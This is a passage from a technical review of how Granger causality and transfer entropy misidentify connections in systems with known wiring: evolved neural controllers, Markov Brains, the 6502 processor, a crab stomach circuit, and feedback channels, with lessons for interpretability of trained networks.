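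The ranking of the methods was reversed in brain recordings from a patient with epilepsy just before a seizure. Full conditioning identified two neighbouring electrode contacts as the source of activity elsewhere, although pairwise tests had shown no influence from them on the cortex. Conditioning on the unit most informative about the supposed cause nearly reproduced that result, but the method that had worked on the chain did not. Stramaglia and colleagues interpret the two contacts as marking where the seizure began, but no one tested this by intervening. They also offer no general rule for choosing which units to condition on.

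## Evolved controllers and logic networks with known wiring

Circuits analyzed by hand show how a Granger test can go wrong, but researchers choose their equations to expose these errors, so they don't show how often the errors occur in a network that does something useful. Small evolved networks are useful for measuring that frequency. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random networks, scores each one at a task, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Nobody designs the resulting circuit, but a researcher can read every connection in it and compare an inferred graph with the known graph, the true pattern of influence.

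Anil Seth reported that a Granger analysis of evolved controllers can predict the effects of damaging them. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami had less success with transfer entropy, which is equivalent to Granger causality for Gaussian data. When they applied it to evolved logic networks, more than half of the links they inferred were false.

### Controllers that keep an eye on a target

In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior* (2005), Seth studied neural networks that steer a simulated head and eye to keep the gaze on a target, a task called target fixation. The target was in a square environment, 100 units on a side, whose opposite edges were joined. A network's fitness score rose with the proportion of time its gaze was on the target and fell with the average distance between where the head pointed and where the eye looked. The score included no measure of how the neurons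 were connected. By changing the structure of the environment, Seth could compare networks that supported fairly simple behaviour with networks that supported richer, more adaptive behaviour.

Seth fitted a vector autoregressive model to the activation traces of a network's neurons during the task. The model predicts each neuron's next value from the recent values of all the neurons, so the Granger test of each link is conditional on the other neurons' activity. Each significant result becomes an arrow in a directed graph.

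The arrows in this graph depend on what the neurons did during the recording, whereas an evolved network's connections stay the same whatever the eye is looking at. A connection can lack an arrow if its source is constant or duplicated, and a shared input can produce an arrow where there is no connection.

Seth described the graphs using causal density and causal flow. Causal density is the proportion of possible arrows that are significant. With $n$ neurons there are $n(n-1)$ possible arrows between different neurons, so 60 significant arrows among 16 neurons would give a density of 60/240, or 0.25. A neuron's causal flow is the number of significant arrows leaving it minus the number arriving. Neurons with a high positive flow are causal sources, and those with a strongly negative flow are causal sinks. The networks with rich behaviour had a higher causal density than those with simple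 behaviour, and a stronger flow from sensory inputs to motor outputs. The sources and sinks were also in different places in the two kinds of network.

Part of the difference in density could come from the environment. In the alternating circuit worked by hand, transfer entropy rose as the source became less predictable, although the wiring stayed the same. A more varied environment also makes a controller's traces less predictable, so more arrows could reach significance even in networks with the same wiring. Recording both kinds of network in the same environment would help show whether the extra density comes from the networks themselves.

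Seth wanted to study causal interactions without disturbing the network, but he used lesions as a check. A lesion is damage to part of a nervous system, equivalent to an ablation in a simulated network. He reports that the analysis "can predict the functional consequences of network lesions". This is the right order for screening with Granger tests, because the prediction comes from the intact network and an intervention then confirms or refutes it. However, the lesions test what a damaged network can still do, rather than testing each inferred influence separately.

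### Darwin X and the causal core

Seth and his colleagues also applied the method to a much more elaborate system, Darwin X, a robot that learned a navigation task in a real environment. Its controller simulated the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, and the surrounding cortex. *Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device* (Krichmar, Seth and colleagues, 2005) reports that units responding to particular places emerged in the model as it combined visual and self-movement cues. The team used time-series analysis to distinguish functional routes through the simulated hippocampus, and based new predictions on the results about how those routes affect the place units and the robot's behaviour.

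Two years later, Seth and Edelman, in *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, narrowed the analysis to the interactions behind a particular output. They start with the units that could have contributed to that output, given the wiring and the recorded activity, and use Granger tests to discard the interactions that don't help with prediction. The causal core is their term for the set of interactions that are significant for the output. The recordings ranged from 450 to 4,994 time steps, and repeating the analysis on each half of every recording gave qualitatively the same results.

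The cores were small compared with the full set of interactions, and they shrank as the robot learned. Seth and Edelman suggest that learning may select specific causal pathways from a varied repertoire. Another possible explanation is that a robot behaves more regularly once it has learned its route. If each unit's own past then predicts it better, the other units improve the prediction less, and interactions will drop out of the core even if every connection works as it did before. Lesioning the interactions that left the core, both early and late in training, would distinguish the two explanations.

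Seth and Edelman already knew the network's connections, and used the Granger test only to identify which of them were active in producing an output. This approach is attractive for neural networks, whose weights are all available, and the results of the second study give an idea of how much knowing the wiring helps.

### Markov Brains

A Markov Brain is a network of binary neurons, either firing (1) or quiet (0), connected by logic gates. Each gate reads its input neurons and writes its result to an output neuron at the next time step. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami allowed only gates with two inputs and a fixed rule, so every gate was one of the 16 logical operations on two bits. Apart from new sensory input, the network's state at one step determines its state at the next. The network can store information across time steps because a gate can copy a neuron's value back to the same neuron or to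 another one.

An artificial genome specified the gates and what they connected. For each of two tasks, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations for 10,000 generations and took one of the best-scoring networks from each population.

The first task was motion detection. Two neighbouring sensory neurons each receive a 0 or a 1 at two consecutive steps, which makes 16 possible patterns. Three count as motion in the preferred direction, three as motion in the opposite direction, and the other ten as stationary. The values of the network's two output neurons should add up to 2 for the preferred direction, 1 for stationary and 0 for the opposite direction. To solve the task, a network has to compare what one sensor receives now with what the other received a step ago, as in a standard model of motion vision in animals. Ninety-eight of the 100 populations produced a perfect circuit.

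The second task, sound localization, uses the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. The network must identify which of five angles a sound came from, with two sensory neurons representing the ears and one output neuron for each angle. This task proved harder, and only 71 populations produced a perfect circuit.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then removed the gates of each perfect circuit one at a time and counted a gate as essential if performance fell without it. The motion detectors averaged 7.92 gates, 5.23 of them essential, and the sound localizers averaged 9.14, 7.13 of them essential. The smallest motion detector had 4 gates and the largest had 17.

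### How much the gates hide

Before recording anything, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated how much information a pairwise transfer entropy test would miss if every gate received independent, fair coin flips. A gate's error is the entropy of its output minus the sum of its two inputs' transfer entropy scores. The error is 0.19 bits for the eight AND-like operations (AND, OR and their variants with one or more values negated), 1 bit for exclusive-or and its negation, and zero for the rest.

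Across its essential gates, the average motion detector had a total of 3.31 bits correctly attributed and 1.33 bits (29 per cent) missed. The average sound localizer had 3.95 bits correctly attributed and 2.39 bits (38 per cent) missed.

These totals are enough to work out how often the evolved circuits used exclusive-or. A copying gate contributes one correct bit and an exclusive-or gate one missed bit, but an AND-like gate contributes only 0.81 bits in total. Each AND-like gate thus leaves the total of correct and missed bits 0.19 short of the number of gates. For motion detectors, the shortfall is

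$$5.23 - (3.31 + 1.33) = 0.59$$

which corresponds to about 3.1 AND-like gates. Those gates also account for 0.59 of the missed bits. The other 0.74 must come from exclusive-or gates or their negation, so there was an average of about 0.7 of them per circuit, or one essential gate in seven. The same calculation for sound localization gives 1.6 per circuit, or between a fifth and a quarter of the essential gates. (It assumes that no essential gate has a constant output.) The worst case for transfer entropy is therefore fairly common in these circuits, and it makes up more than half of the missed information in both tasks.

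Evolution had all 16 operations available here, so exclusive-or was as easy to find as AND. A network of ordinary artificial neurons needs several neurons to compute exclusive-or, so these proportions may not hold for such networks.

The missed information is not strictly the lower bound that Tehrani-Saleh and Adami describe. They call it one because it leaves out sampling error and the complications of loops and chains, but the figures also depend on each input being equally likely to be 0 or 1. Kořenek and colleagues calculated that the influence of an exclusive-or gate's inputs is no longer completely hidden once one input favours 0 or 1, and there is no reason to expect neurons in a working circuit to be balanced.

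Feedback further widens the gap between the calculation and a running circuit. If a neuron's new value is the AND of its own last value and another neuron's, the other neuron scores 0.5 bits and the neuron's own past scores 0.31, although the two inputs play the same role in the rule. These scores assume that the neuron's last value was equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a circuit running without intervention, the neuron would switch to 0 the first time either input was 0 and stay there, after which every score would be zero.

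### What counts as a real link

The known graph for a Markov Brain cannot be read directly from its gates. Some gates output 0 whatever they receive, and Tehrani-Saleh and Adami did not count their inputs as influences. Several gates can also write to the same neuron. Suppose a neuron fires if either of two gates outputs a 1. The first gate does so only when X and W are both 1, and the second only when X is 1 and W is 0. The neuron then copies X, because one of the gates outputs a 1 whenever X is 1, whatever the value of W. W therefore has no influence on the neuron, even though it feeds into both gates.

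To catch such cases, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami worked out each neuron's next value as a logical function of all the others, using a table of every possible network state. With 16 neurons, the table has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, rows. One neuron influences another if changing the first would change the second's next value in at least one row, so using the table amounts to intervening in every possible state. They still call the resulting graph only an approximation to the true information flow.

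They then recorded all the neurons of each perfect circuit through all the possible trials of its task, and calculated the transfer entropy for every pair of neurons with a lag of one step. Any value above zero counted as a link. These are the average results:

| | Motion detection | Sound localization |
|---|---|---|
| Real links reported (hits) | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False links reported (false alarms) | 15.2 | 34.4 |
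| Hit rate | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Share of reported links that are real | 46% | 38% |

The last row follows from the first two. False links make up 54 per cent of the average motion graph and 62 per cent of the average sound graph, but a reader who saw only the two rates would probably think the test had done rather well, particularly on motion detection.

### Why low false-alarm rates give bad graphs

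The two rates are fractions of very different totals. Sixteen neurons make 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's effect on itself. From the hits and the hit rate, the average motion detector has about 19 real links, which leaves about 237 pairs with no link. The test reports 69.8 per cent of the 19 and 6.4 per cent of the 237:

$$0.698 \times 19 \approx 13, \qquad 0.064 \times 237 \approx 15$$

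False positives outnumber true positives here, despite the low false-positive rate, because there are far more negatives than positives. The same base-rate problem arises in screening healthy people for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even with an accurate test.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of all pairs have a real link, $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of reported links that are real is

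$$\frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For the motion detectors, $\pi$ is about 0.07. For 90 per cent of the reported links to be real at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.6 per cent, about a tenth of what it was.

The problem gets worse in larger networks, because they are usually sparser. A network of 1,000 units, each receiving input from ten others, has 10,000 real links among roughly a million pairs. With the rates from motion detection, a researcher would get about 7,000 real links and 63,000 false ones, so only one reported link in ten would be real.

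Using the test to choose which connections to intervene on first would still save considerable effort, although the graph it produces would be misleading as a circuit diagram. In a motion detector, 46 per cent of the reported links are real, about six times the 7 per cent expected from picking pairs at random. For sound localization, the improvement is nearly fourfold. In both tasks, only about 2.5 per cent of the pairs that the test rejected had a real link.

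Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tried thresholds between 0 and 1 bit, and plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each. Raising the threshold removes false links but also lowers the hit rate. In motion detection, 30 per cent of real links had zero transfer entropy, as did 19 per cent in sound localization, so no threshold can recover them without accepting every pair.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed links to exclusive-or gates and to AND-like gates, which partly conceal an input's influence. Another likely cause is that a recording covers few of the states in the logic table. Sixteen motion trials with two steps of input each can take a network through only a tiny fraction of its 65,536 states. If W affects Y only in states that never occur during the task, the known graph contains a link from W to Y but the recording contains no evidence of it. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami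 mention that presenting every sensory pattern does not produce every firing pattern, but they still count these cases as errors. Omitting such a link would be correct for someone who wants to know how the circuit does its task.

### Links that ran backwards

Some of the false links pointed from a neuron to one that comes before it in the circuit, which is causally impossible. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami suggest that periodic signals can produce such accidental correlations. For example, let X repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1 forever, and let Y copy X one step later. In X, a 1 is always followed by a 0, but a 0 can be followed by either 0 or 1, depending on whether it is the first 0 or the second. Y shows which 0 it is, because Y holds X's previous value. If Y is 1, X is on its first 0 and will be 0 again, and if Y is 0, X is on its second 0 and will become 1.

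X is 0 two-thirds of the time, and in those cases Y provides one bit of information about X's next value, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is 0.67 bits. The transfer entropy from X to Y, the true direction, is also 0.67 bits, so no threshold can separate the false link from the real one.

The backward link appears because the test uses only one step of X's own past. With two steps, X's past predicts X perfectly and the false link disappears. The real link disappears too, because Y's last two values also predict Y perfectly.

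One step is the right lag for measuring one neuron's influence on another in a Markov Brain, because the network's next state depends only on its current one. For this reason, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami say that one step of history is obviously the best choice, but a single neuron's last value may not contain everything its own past can reveal about its future. In the example, X's value two steps back carries information that its last value lacks.

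The input is another probable source of false links. A sound from the right reaches the right ear first, so activity in one sensory neuron helps predict activity in the other, although neither affects the other. The sound is a common driver of both, and the predictive relationship carries over to neurons further along. The motion trials avoid this because they include every combination of two sensors and two steps, so the first step doesn't help predict the second. This may partly explain why the false-alarm rate was more than twice as high for sound.

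It would also explain why the calculation from gate types and the recordings give different answers about which task is harder. The calculation implies that a test should miss more in sound localization, but the hit rate there was higher. The sound graphs were worse because they had more false links, and the calculation covers only missed information.

### Favourable conditions

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami had better conditions than researchers who record from brains. They worked with noiseless neurons, recorded every one, and knew the correct lag. They also had data from every possible trial, so sampling variation was not a problem. Researchers who record from a trained network can have most of these advantages, but they cannot run a language model on every possible text.

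One advantage, recording every neuron, did little to improve the estimates, though Tehrani-Saleh and Adami presume it made them more accurate. A pairwise test uses data from only two neurons at a time and leaves out the other 14.

Full conditioning would probably not have corrected the results. In a network without noise, the complete state determines each neuron's next value. Once the test conditions on every neuron except X, X can add information only if the recording includes two moments when all the other neurons were in the same state but the target neuron's next value differed, which is in effect a natural ablation of X. With 16 neurons and so few states visited, such pairs must be rare, and a fully conditional test would replace many of the false links with missed ones.

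### Predicting lesions and recovering links

Seth's result and those of Tehrani-Saleh and Adami are compatible, because a graph can be a good guide to which neurons matter even if most of its links are wrong. Suppose that in a 16-neuron network, one neuron influences eight others and a second influences only one. At the error rates from the motion-detection task, the test would report an average of about 6.1 outgoing links for the first (5.6 real and 0.5 false) and 1.7 for the second (0.7 real and 1.0 false). More than half of the second neuron's reported links are false, but the ranking of the two neurons is right. If the errors are independent, it will be right in the great majority of recordings. Lesioning both neurons and finding that the first matters more would confirm the ranking but provide hardly any evidence about the individual links.

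A lesion also tests whether the network needs a unit for its task, which is different from whether the unit influences anything. In the Markov Brains, about a third of the gates in the motion detectors and a fifth of those in the sound localizers could be knocked out without any loss of performance. The known graph still includes any links through those gates that can change a neuron's next value. A Granger graph inferred from activity recorded during the task could agree well with the lesions and badly with the known graph, or the reverse.

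Seth's standard of comparison, the effect of lesions, is closer to what most interpretability researchers want, since they usually ask which components produce a behaviour. But lesioning units one at a time can give a biased picture of what each contributes, as *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) found in a small game-playing network. The standard is also easier to meet by accident. A neuron with many strong connections will tend to have many significant arrows in the Granger graph and to do damage when it is removed, so a simple count of its connections might predict the effects of lesions about as well as the graph does. The graph is worth computing only if it predicts them better than such a count, or than the size of the neuron's activity.

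*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (2024) lesioned many combinations of units in toy examples and artificial neural networks. It concluded that a unit's recorded activity may not usually be informative about what the unit contributes, because the rest of the network transforms that activity before it affects the output. A Granger test that includes the output as one of its series partly meets this objection, since it measures a relationship between a unit and the output, but a test that covers only pairs of internal units does not.

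The two studies also applied different tests to different kinds of networks. Seth's networks were solving a continuous control problem, and his regressions conditioned on the other neurons, which should remove many of the false links that common drivers and chains create. The pairwise transfer entropy used on the Markov Brains had no protection against those false links. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the test used, separately from how each study scored its results.

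Knowing the wiring would help with the Markov Brains just as it did with Darwin X. Suppose the gates narrowed the 256 pairs in a motion detector to 40 candidates, including all 19 real links. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the test would find 13 real links and only one or two false ones, so about 90 per cent of the links it found would be real. The false-alarm rate would probably be higher among connected pairs, which are more likely to share inputs, but the wiring would rule out most of the 15 false links before the test began.

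Tehrani-Saleh and Adami knocked out every gate and recorded every neuron in 169 perfect circuits, but they used the knockouts only to decide which gates to include in their calculation of missed information. The same data are enough to compare the two standards directly. One could rank each circuit's gates by the transfer entropy through them and check the ranking against the knockouts to see whether a graph with so many false links can still predict which gates a circuit needs.

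## A games processor and a rhythmic nerve circuit

The Markov Brains were small enough for Tehrani-Saleh and Adami to tabulate every possible state. Nobody can do that for a system with thousands of parts, but people know the wiring of some larger systems because they built or mapped them. One is the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer processor with 3,510 transistors. Another is a much smaller circuit of living nerve cells that controls part of a crab's stomach.

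### Five regions of a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the 6502 processor as if it were a brain. Other researchers had reconstructed the chip from microscope photographs, accurately enough for a simulator to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing, and applied standard neuroscience methods to the recordings. Engineers already understand how a processor works, so it was easy to judge whether each method described it correctly.

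An electrode in a brain often picks up the combined activity of many nearby cells. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording added up the transistor switching in each of five regions of the chip, using weights that followed a bell curve (standard deviation 500 micrometres), and smoothed each total over four time steps. Two regions were parts of the decoder, which turns each instruction into control signals. The others contained the status bits, which record facts about recent results; the registers, which hold the bytes in use; and the accumulator, a register for the results of arithmetic.

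They then took 100 one-millisecond stretches from each game and ran Granger tests between pairs of regions, conditional on the other three. They tried 1 to 31 lags and chose 20, where a criterion that penalises extra coefficients levelled off. With five regions, each full equation has 100 coefficients.

| Influence | Where the test found it | The chip's design |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder to status bits | All three games | Real |
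| Decoder to registers | All three games | Real |
| Registers to accumulator | All three games | Real |
| Between the two decoder parts | Donkey Kong only | The parts work independently |
| Accumulator to registers | Missing in Pitfall | Real |

Jonas and Kording conclude that the test gave some high-level insight but revealed little about how the processor works. They didn't score all 20 possible links, so there is no error rate to compare with the one for the Markov Brains.

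The two errors may have different causes. Both parts of the decoder receive the same instruction, which none of the five signals records directly, so this common driver could have produced the false link. That doesn't explain why the link appeared in only one game, though. The missing link in Pitfall might not be an error, because the game's code may rarely have copied the accumulator into another register during the tenth of a second recorded. Counting those instructions in the simulator could settle this.

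### What averaging does to the question

With regional signals, the test checks whether the amount of switching around the registers helps predict the amount of switching around the accumulator, rather than whether the registers' contents affect the accumulator's. Changing a register from 0 to 1 flips one bit, and so does changing it from 0 to 128. The two changes could look nearly the same in the regional signal, although they lead to very different sums.

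Averaging can completely hide a real influence. Suppose a region has two independent units, each with variance 1, and a target receives 0.5 times the first minus 0.5 times the second, plus noise of variance 0.25. The Granger index from the pair to the target is $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.10. But the index from the average of the two units is 0, because a rise in the first unit pushes the target up and an equal rise in the second pushes it down, leaving the average uncorrelated with the target.

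Averaging units together also makes conditional tests less effective. In the common-driver circuit worked by hand, the false link had an index of 1.02, which fell to 0 when the regressions included the driver. If they include only the average of the driver and an unrelated unit of the same variance, the index falls only to 0.59.

The width of the bell curve is also a problem unless the weighting stops at the edge of each region, because many of the same transistors contribute to the signals from nearby regions. Even if transistors were evenly spread and switched independently, the signals from two regions whose centres are a millimetre apart would have a correlation of 0.37.

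Climate scientists face the same difficulty when they reduce a map of temperatures to one number. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* that the causal graph of the averages has no theoretical correspondence to the graph of the original groups. More careful summaries have the same weakness. If a researcher keeps only the pattern that explains the most variation in each group, the test will miss the main influence when it runs through the second most important pattern.

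*Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) describes one alternative, which is to test all the individual variables and then derive the links between groups. This requires many tests, and the resulting arrows between two groups may point both ways. Ninad and colleagues prefer to treat each group as a single vector, which avoids both problems but needs tests that work in many dimensions. In a neural network, a layer's mean activation is a regional average in this sense.

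### One transistor at a time

In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) studied the same chip and found that using smaller units does not solve every problem. They disturbed each transistor in turn and counted another as affected if its state changed within the next half-cycle of the chip's clock. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs had such a link.

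They then tried to find these links from undisturbed recordings. They scored each method by average precision, which is roughly the share of real links among its highest-ranked pairs, averaged over different cut-offs. Pairwise Granger tests scored 0.12 to 0.13, depending on the game. Random guessing would score about 0.01 in a recording with so few links, so a researcher who followed the Granger ranking would waste many fewer interventions. But ordinary correlation, which gives both directions of a link the same score, reached 0.10 to 0.13, so the Granger test gained almost nothing here from using the order of events.

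A small transformer did much better, scoring 0.44 to 0.49. Wang and Kording trained it on examples from other transistors, labelled with the results of disturbing those transistors. Collecting such labels is impractical in medicine, but researchers who study neural networks could produce plenty of them, since an intervention takes only computing time.

The disturbances also showed that the pattern of influence changes from moment to moment, which a graph summarising a whole recording cannot represent. One transistor indirectly connected to the clock affected many others at one point in the recording and hardly any at another.

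### A rhythm in a crab's stomach

The pyloric network moves filters in the crab's stomach that let small food particles through and hold back larger ones for more chewing, as Srinivasan and Stevens explain in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (2011). Three groups of cells fire in bursts about once a second, always in the order PD, LP, PY. PD includes the pacemaker. Every possible connection between the groups exists except the one from PY to PD, and all five are inhibitory.

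Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, recorded this circuit in four crabs. They converted the firing into smooth rates and ran the test using the preceding 400 milliseconds of each group's activity, about 40 per cent of a cycle. In all four animals the test found links from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD. These links form a loop that follows the order of firing. The first two are real connections, but PY has no connection to PD, and the test missed the circuit's other three connections.

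PY can affect PD indirectly, through LP, but Kispersky and colleagues argue that 400 milliseconds is too short for the test to detect that route. They suspected that the rhythm caused the false connection, so they built a model with the same wiring in which the cells fired irregularly. In this model, the test found four of the five real connections and did not find the false one (P = 0.33). The fifth, from PD to PY, just missed significance (P = 0.06), although Srinivasan and Stevens describe it as recovered.

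The irregular model also had simpler cells and a shorter window, so rhythm was not the only difference. A closer comparison used 84 models that were more realistic, all with the connection from PY to PD set to zero. The average Granger index for that connection was 0.22 in models with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in those with an abnormal one. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the reported P value of 0.0044 suggests. The 84 models were 12 networks simulated at seven temperatures each, and the significance test was calculated as if they were independent. For the five real connections, the index had no clear relationship with connection strength.

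### Why everything predicts everything

A cycle that repeats exactly makes the mechanism clear. In this example, one cycle lasts ten steps, with PD active in steps 1 to 3, LP in steps 4 to 6 and PY in steps 7 to 10. At each step, the test uses the previous four steps, which is 40 per cent of the cycle, as in the crabs.

PD is silent for seven steps in a row, so its last four values are all zero at four points in each cycle. It fires next at only one of those points. PY's past identifies that point when PD's own past cannot, because PD fires when PY has been active for exactly four steps. PY therefore provides 0.32 bits per step about PD's next value, whether or not the two are connected.

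The same reasoning applies to every other pair. The transfer entropy is 0.32 bits for four of the six directions and 0.28 bits for the two that lead to PY. The nonexistent connection scores as high as any real one, so any threshold that removes it also removes real connections.

Lengthening the window to seven steps reduces all six scores to zero, removing the real links along with the false one, because each group's own past is then enough to predict what it does next. Conditioning on the third group has the same effect even with four steps, because the receiving group's past and the third group's past together determine the position in the cycle. As in the repeating patterns worked by hand, the activity contains no evidence about which connections exist. That evidence has to come from irregularities, such as a late burst in one group that delays the next.

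### Getting the crab circuit right

Real bursts do vary a little, and two later methods used this variation. Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013), in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity*, fitted a model that predicts individual nerve impulses, and ranked connections by how strongly one group's impulses changed another's chance of firing. The nonexistent connection came last in all four crabs. To get the correct wiring diagram from this ranking, they still needed a threshold, which they based on prior knowledge of roughly how many connections to expect.

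Granger scores from the same model failed to rank the nonexistent connection as the weakest in any of the four crabs. The linear model failed with either kind of score, and Gerhard and colleagues found a simple sign that it was unsuitable. When they ran it forward from a recording, its activity began to diverge within a few seconds, while the impulse-based model usually kept up the rhythm for at least 500 seconds. Anyone who fits a Granger model to a neural network can make the same check.

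The other method still uses transfer entropy but measures the exact times between impulses instead of sorting them into bins. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* applied it to nine simulations of the circuit. Across all nine, it missed a connection twice and made no other errors, whereas the standard binned version found the false link from PY to PD every time. A method can rule out that link only if it captures PD's own history in full, and wide bins blur that history.

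Rhythmic activity does not always make Granger causality unreliable. Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues (2026), in *On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate*, simulated seven brain regions with four different rhythms. Conditional tests, corrected for the number of links tested, found nearly all the real connections and a few false ones, while pairwise tests found many false ones. The simulated regions differed in rhythm, whereas the crab's cells repeat a single sequence in a nearly fixed order. Problems arise when units share a cycle, because each unit's timing can then be predicted from any other's.

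### Clocks, loops and repeated text

Components of a neural network can also share a cycle. A recurrent network may settle into a loop of states. A language model may write a list in which every item takes eight tokens. If one attention head responds to each item's number and another to the comma at its end, the first head's activity will predict the second's at a fixed lag, even if neither affects the other. Tables, verse and computer code can produce similar cycles.

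Recording the clock does not always prevent false links. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* includes a test in which two units copy a slightly irregular clock after different delays. The standard method produced a false link from one copy to the other in all ten runs, even though it conditioned on the clock. The continuous-time method did not. Binning is less of a concern in a language model because token positions are already discrete, but the window must still reach back to the relevant part of the cycle.

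A researcher should therefore look for repeating peaks in each trace's correlation with its own past before running any Granger test. If there are any, the best remedy is to change the input, for example by using lists whose items vary in length. Lengthening the window works less well, because in a regular cycle it removes real links along with false ones. If a link appears only on repetitive text, the repetition is the most likely explanation, and the researcher should test the link with an intervention before claiming that it is causal.

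### From a processor to a trained network

Jonas and Kording warn that "we should be skeptical about generalizing from processors to the brain." Brains are analog, slower and far more parallel. Their cells have many more inputs than a transistor, and brains evolved instead of being designed by a small team. But these differences don't lead Jonas and Kording to dismiss the failures. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful in brains, which also have modules and rhythms.

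Trained networks resemble the brain in that their neurons can have thousands of inputs and nobody designed their circuits. They are more like the chip in other ways: a researcher can record every part and repeat a run exactly, and the fixed wiring does different things depending on its instructions. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that neuroscience methods are highly relevant to neural networks because both fields study complex systems that work well but are hard to understand. If that resemblance justifies borrowing the methods, we should also expect some of the same failures.

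The caution applies most to error rates, because a few links among five regions of a chip are too little evidence to estimate the rate in a language model. It applies less to the errors from averaging and shared cycles, which follow from the arithmetic of prediction and will occur in any system whose signals are averaged or share a cycle. Srinivasan and Stevens also expect Granger tests to fail wherever a network has redundant parts, since such a network can produce the same output without any one particular connection. Trained networks often have redundant parts, but the crab experiments don't test this prediction because they varied the rhythm and not the redundancy.

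## Small classifiers in which information flow was checked by pruning

The tests on the games processor and the crab's stomach were meant to find which parts influence which others. People who study a trained classifier often ask a narrower question, such as which of its parts carry information about an applicant's sex through to the decision. A Granger index isn't specific to any particular information, so a large index from A to B doesn't show that the information of interest travels from A to B. It may even travel from B to A.

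### A message that travels against the larger index

*Is the direction of greater Granger causal influence the same...* (Venkatesh and Grover, 2015) constructs such a case. A sender has a number $M$ to communicate to a receiver over a noisy channel. The receiver repeatedly sends back its current estimate of $M$ over a second, less noisy channel.

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, work through the simplest version, in which the return channel has no noise at all. The sender first transmits $M$ itself, and the receiver takes whatever arrives as its first estimate. From then on the sender transmits only the error in the latest estimate. The receiver corrects its estimate by a fraction of what arrives: half in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. If $S_i$ is the sender's transmission in round $i$, $N_i$ the noise and $E_i$ the estimate,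 then after the first round

$$S_i = M - E_{i-1}, \qquad E_i = E_{i-1} + \tfrac{1}{i}\,(S_i + N_i)$$

Suppose $M$ is 10 and the noise in the first three rounds is 2, 1 and −3. The first estimate is 12, so the sender transmits −2. This arrives as −1, and the receiver adds half of it to get 11.5. The sender then transmits −1.5, which arrives as −4.5, and the receiver adds a third of it to get 10. This estimate is exact because the noise happens to average zero over the three rounds. In general, the estimate equals $M$ plus the average of the noise so far, so it gets closer to $M$ over time.

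To compare the two Granger indices, suppose the pair repeat this exchange many times, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and with $M$ varying so widely that the receiver has effectively no prior information about it. The two histories together predict the sender's next transmission exactly, because adding any earlier transmission to the estimate it corrected gives $M$, and subtracting the latest estimate from $M$ gives the next transmission. Without the receiver's history, the effect of the latest noise is unknown and some error remains. The index from receiver to sender is therefore infinite.

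In the other direction, new noise enters every estimate, so even with both histories the prediction error has variance $\sigma^2/i^2$. Leaving out the sender's history makes this variance $i/(i-1)$ times as large, because the receiver's own past reveals $M$ only approximately. The index from sender to receiver is $\ln\big(i/(i-1)\big)$, which falls from 0.69 in the second round to 0.11 in the tenth, even though all the information about $M$ comes from the sender.

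These values follow from the equations, so better measurements would not change them. When the return channel has a little noise, the index from receiver to sender is finite but still larger than the index from sender to receiver. Venkatesh and Grover found the same ordering when $M$ drifts over time, which gives both series stable statistics. *Defining and Inferring Flows of Information in Neural Circuits*, a summary on Venkatesh's website, adds that the counterexample also applies to transfer entropy.

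Both indices describe influence correctly. If someone raised the receiver's estimate by 1, the sender's next transmission would fall by exactly 1. But the larger index does not necessarily show which way the message travels. Venkatesh and Grover compare the exchange to Twenty Questions, in which one player's questions determine what the other has to answer, but knowledge of the hidden object passes from the answerer to the questioner.

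Economists found a related problem with feedback in the 1980s. Willem Buiter's *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* describes models in which a government sets a policy instrument by a rule that responds to the economy. The instrument controls its target effectively but does not Granger-cause it, and in some cases the target Granger-causes the instrument.

### Following a chosen message

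Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover propose choosing the message $M$ first and then finding which connections carry information about it. They require any definition of this flow to ensure that if no connection carries information about $M$ at one step, none does later.

Defining information flow as plain dependence between a signal and $M$ fails the check. Suppose a node combines a one-bit message $M$ with a random bit $K$ and sends $M \oplus K$ along one connection while $K$ travels along another. Neither signal depends on $M$ by itself, as in the exclusive-or circuit worked by hand, but the next node can combine them and recover $M$. Conditioning each signal on all the others solves this case, but it fails if two more connections carry copies of $M \oplus K$ and $K$, because a signal adds no information once its copy is known. The definition that passes counts a connection as carrying information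 about $M$ if its signal is informative about $M$ given at least one set of the other signals at that step, including the empty set.

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted the definition to artificial neural networks. All of a neuron's outgoing connections carry the same activation multiplied by different weights, so they defined the flow for the neuron first:

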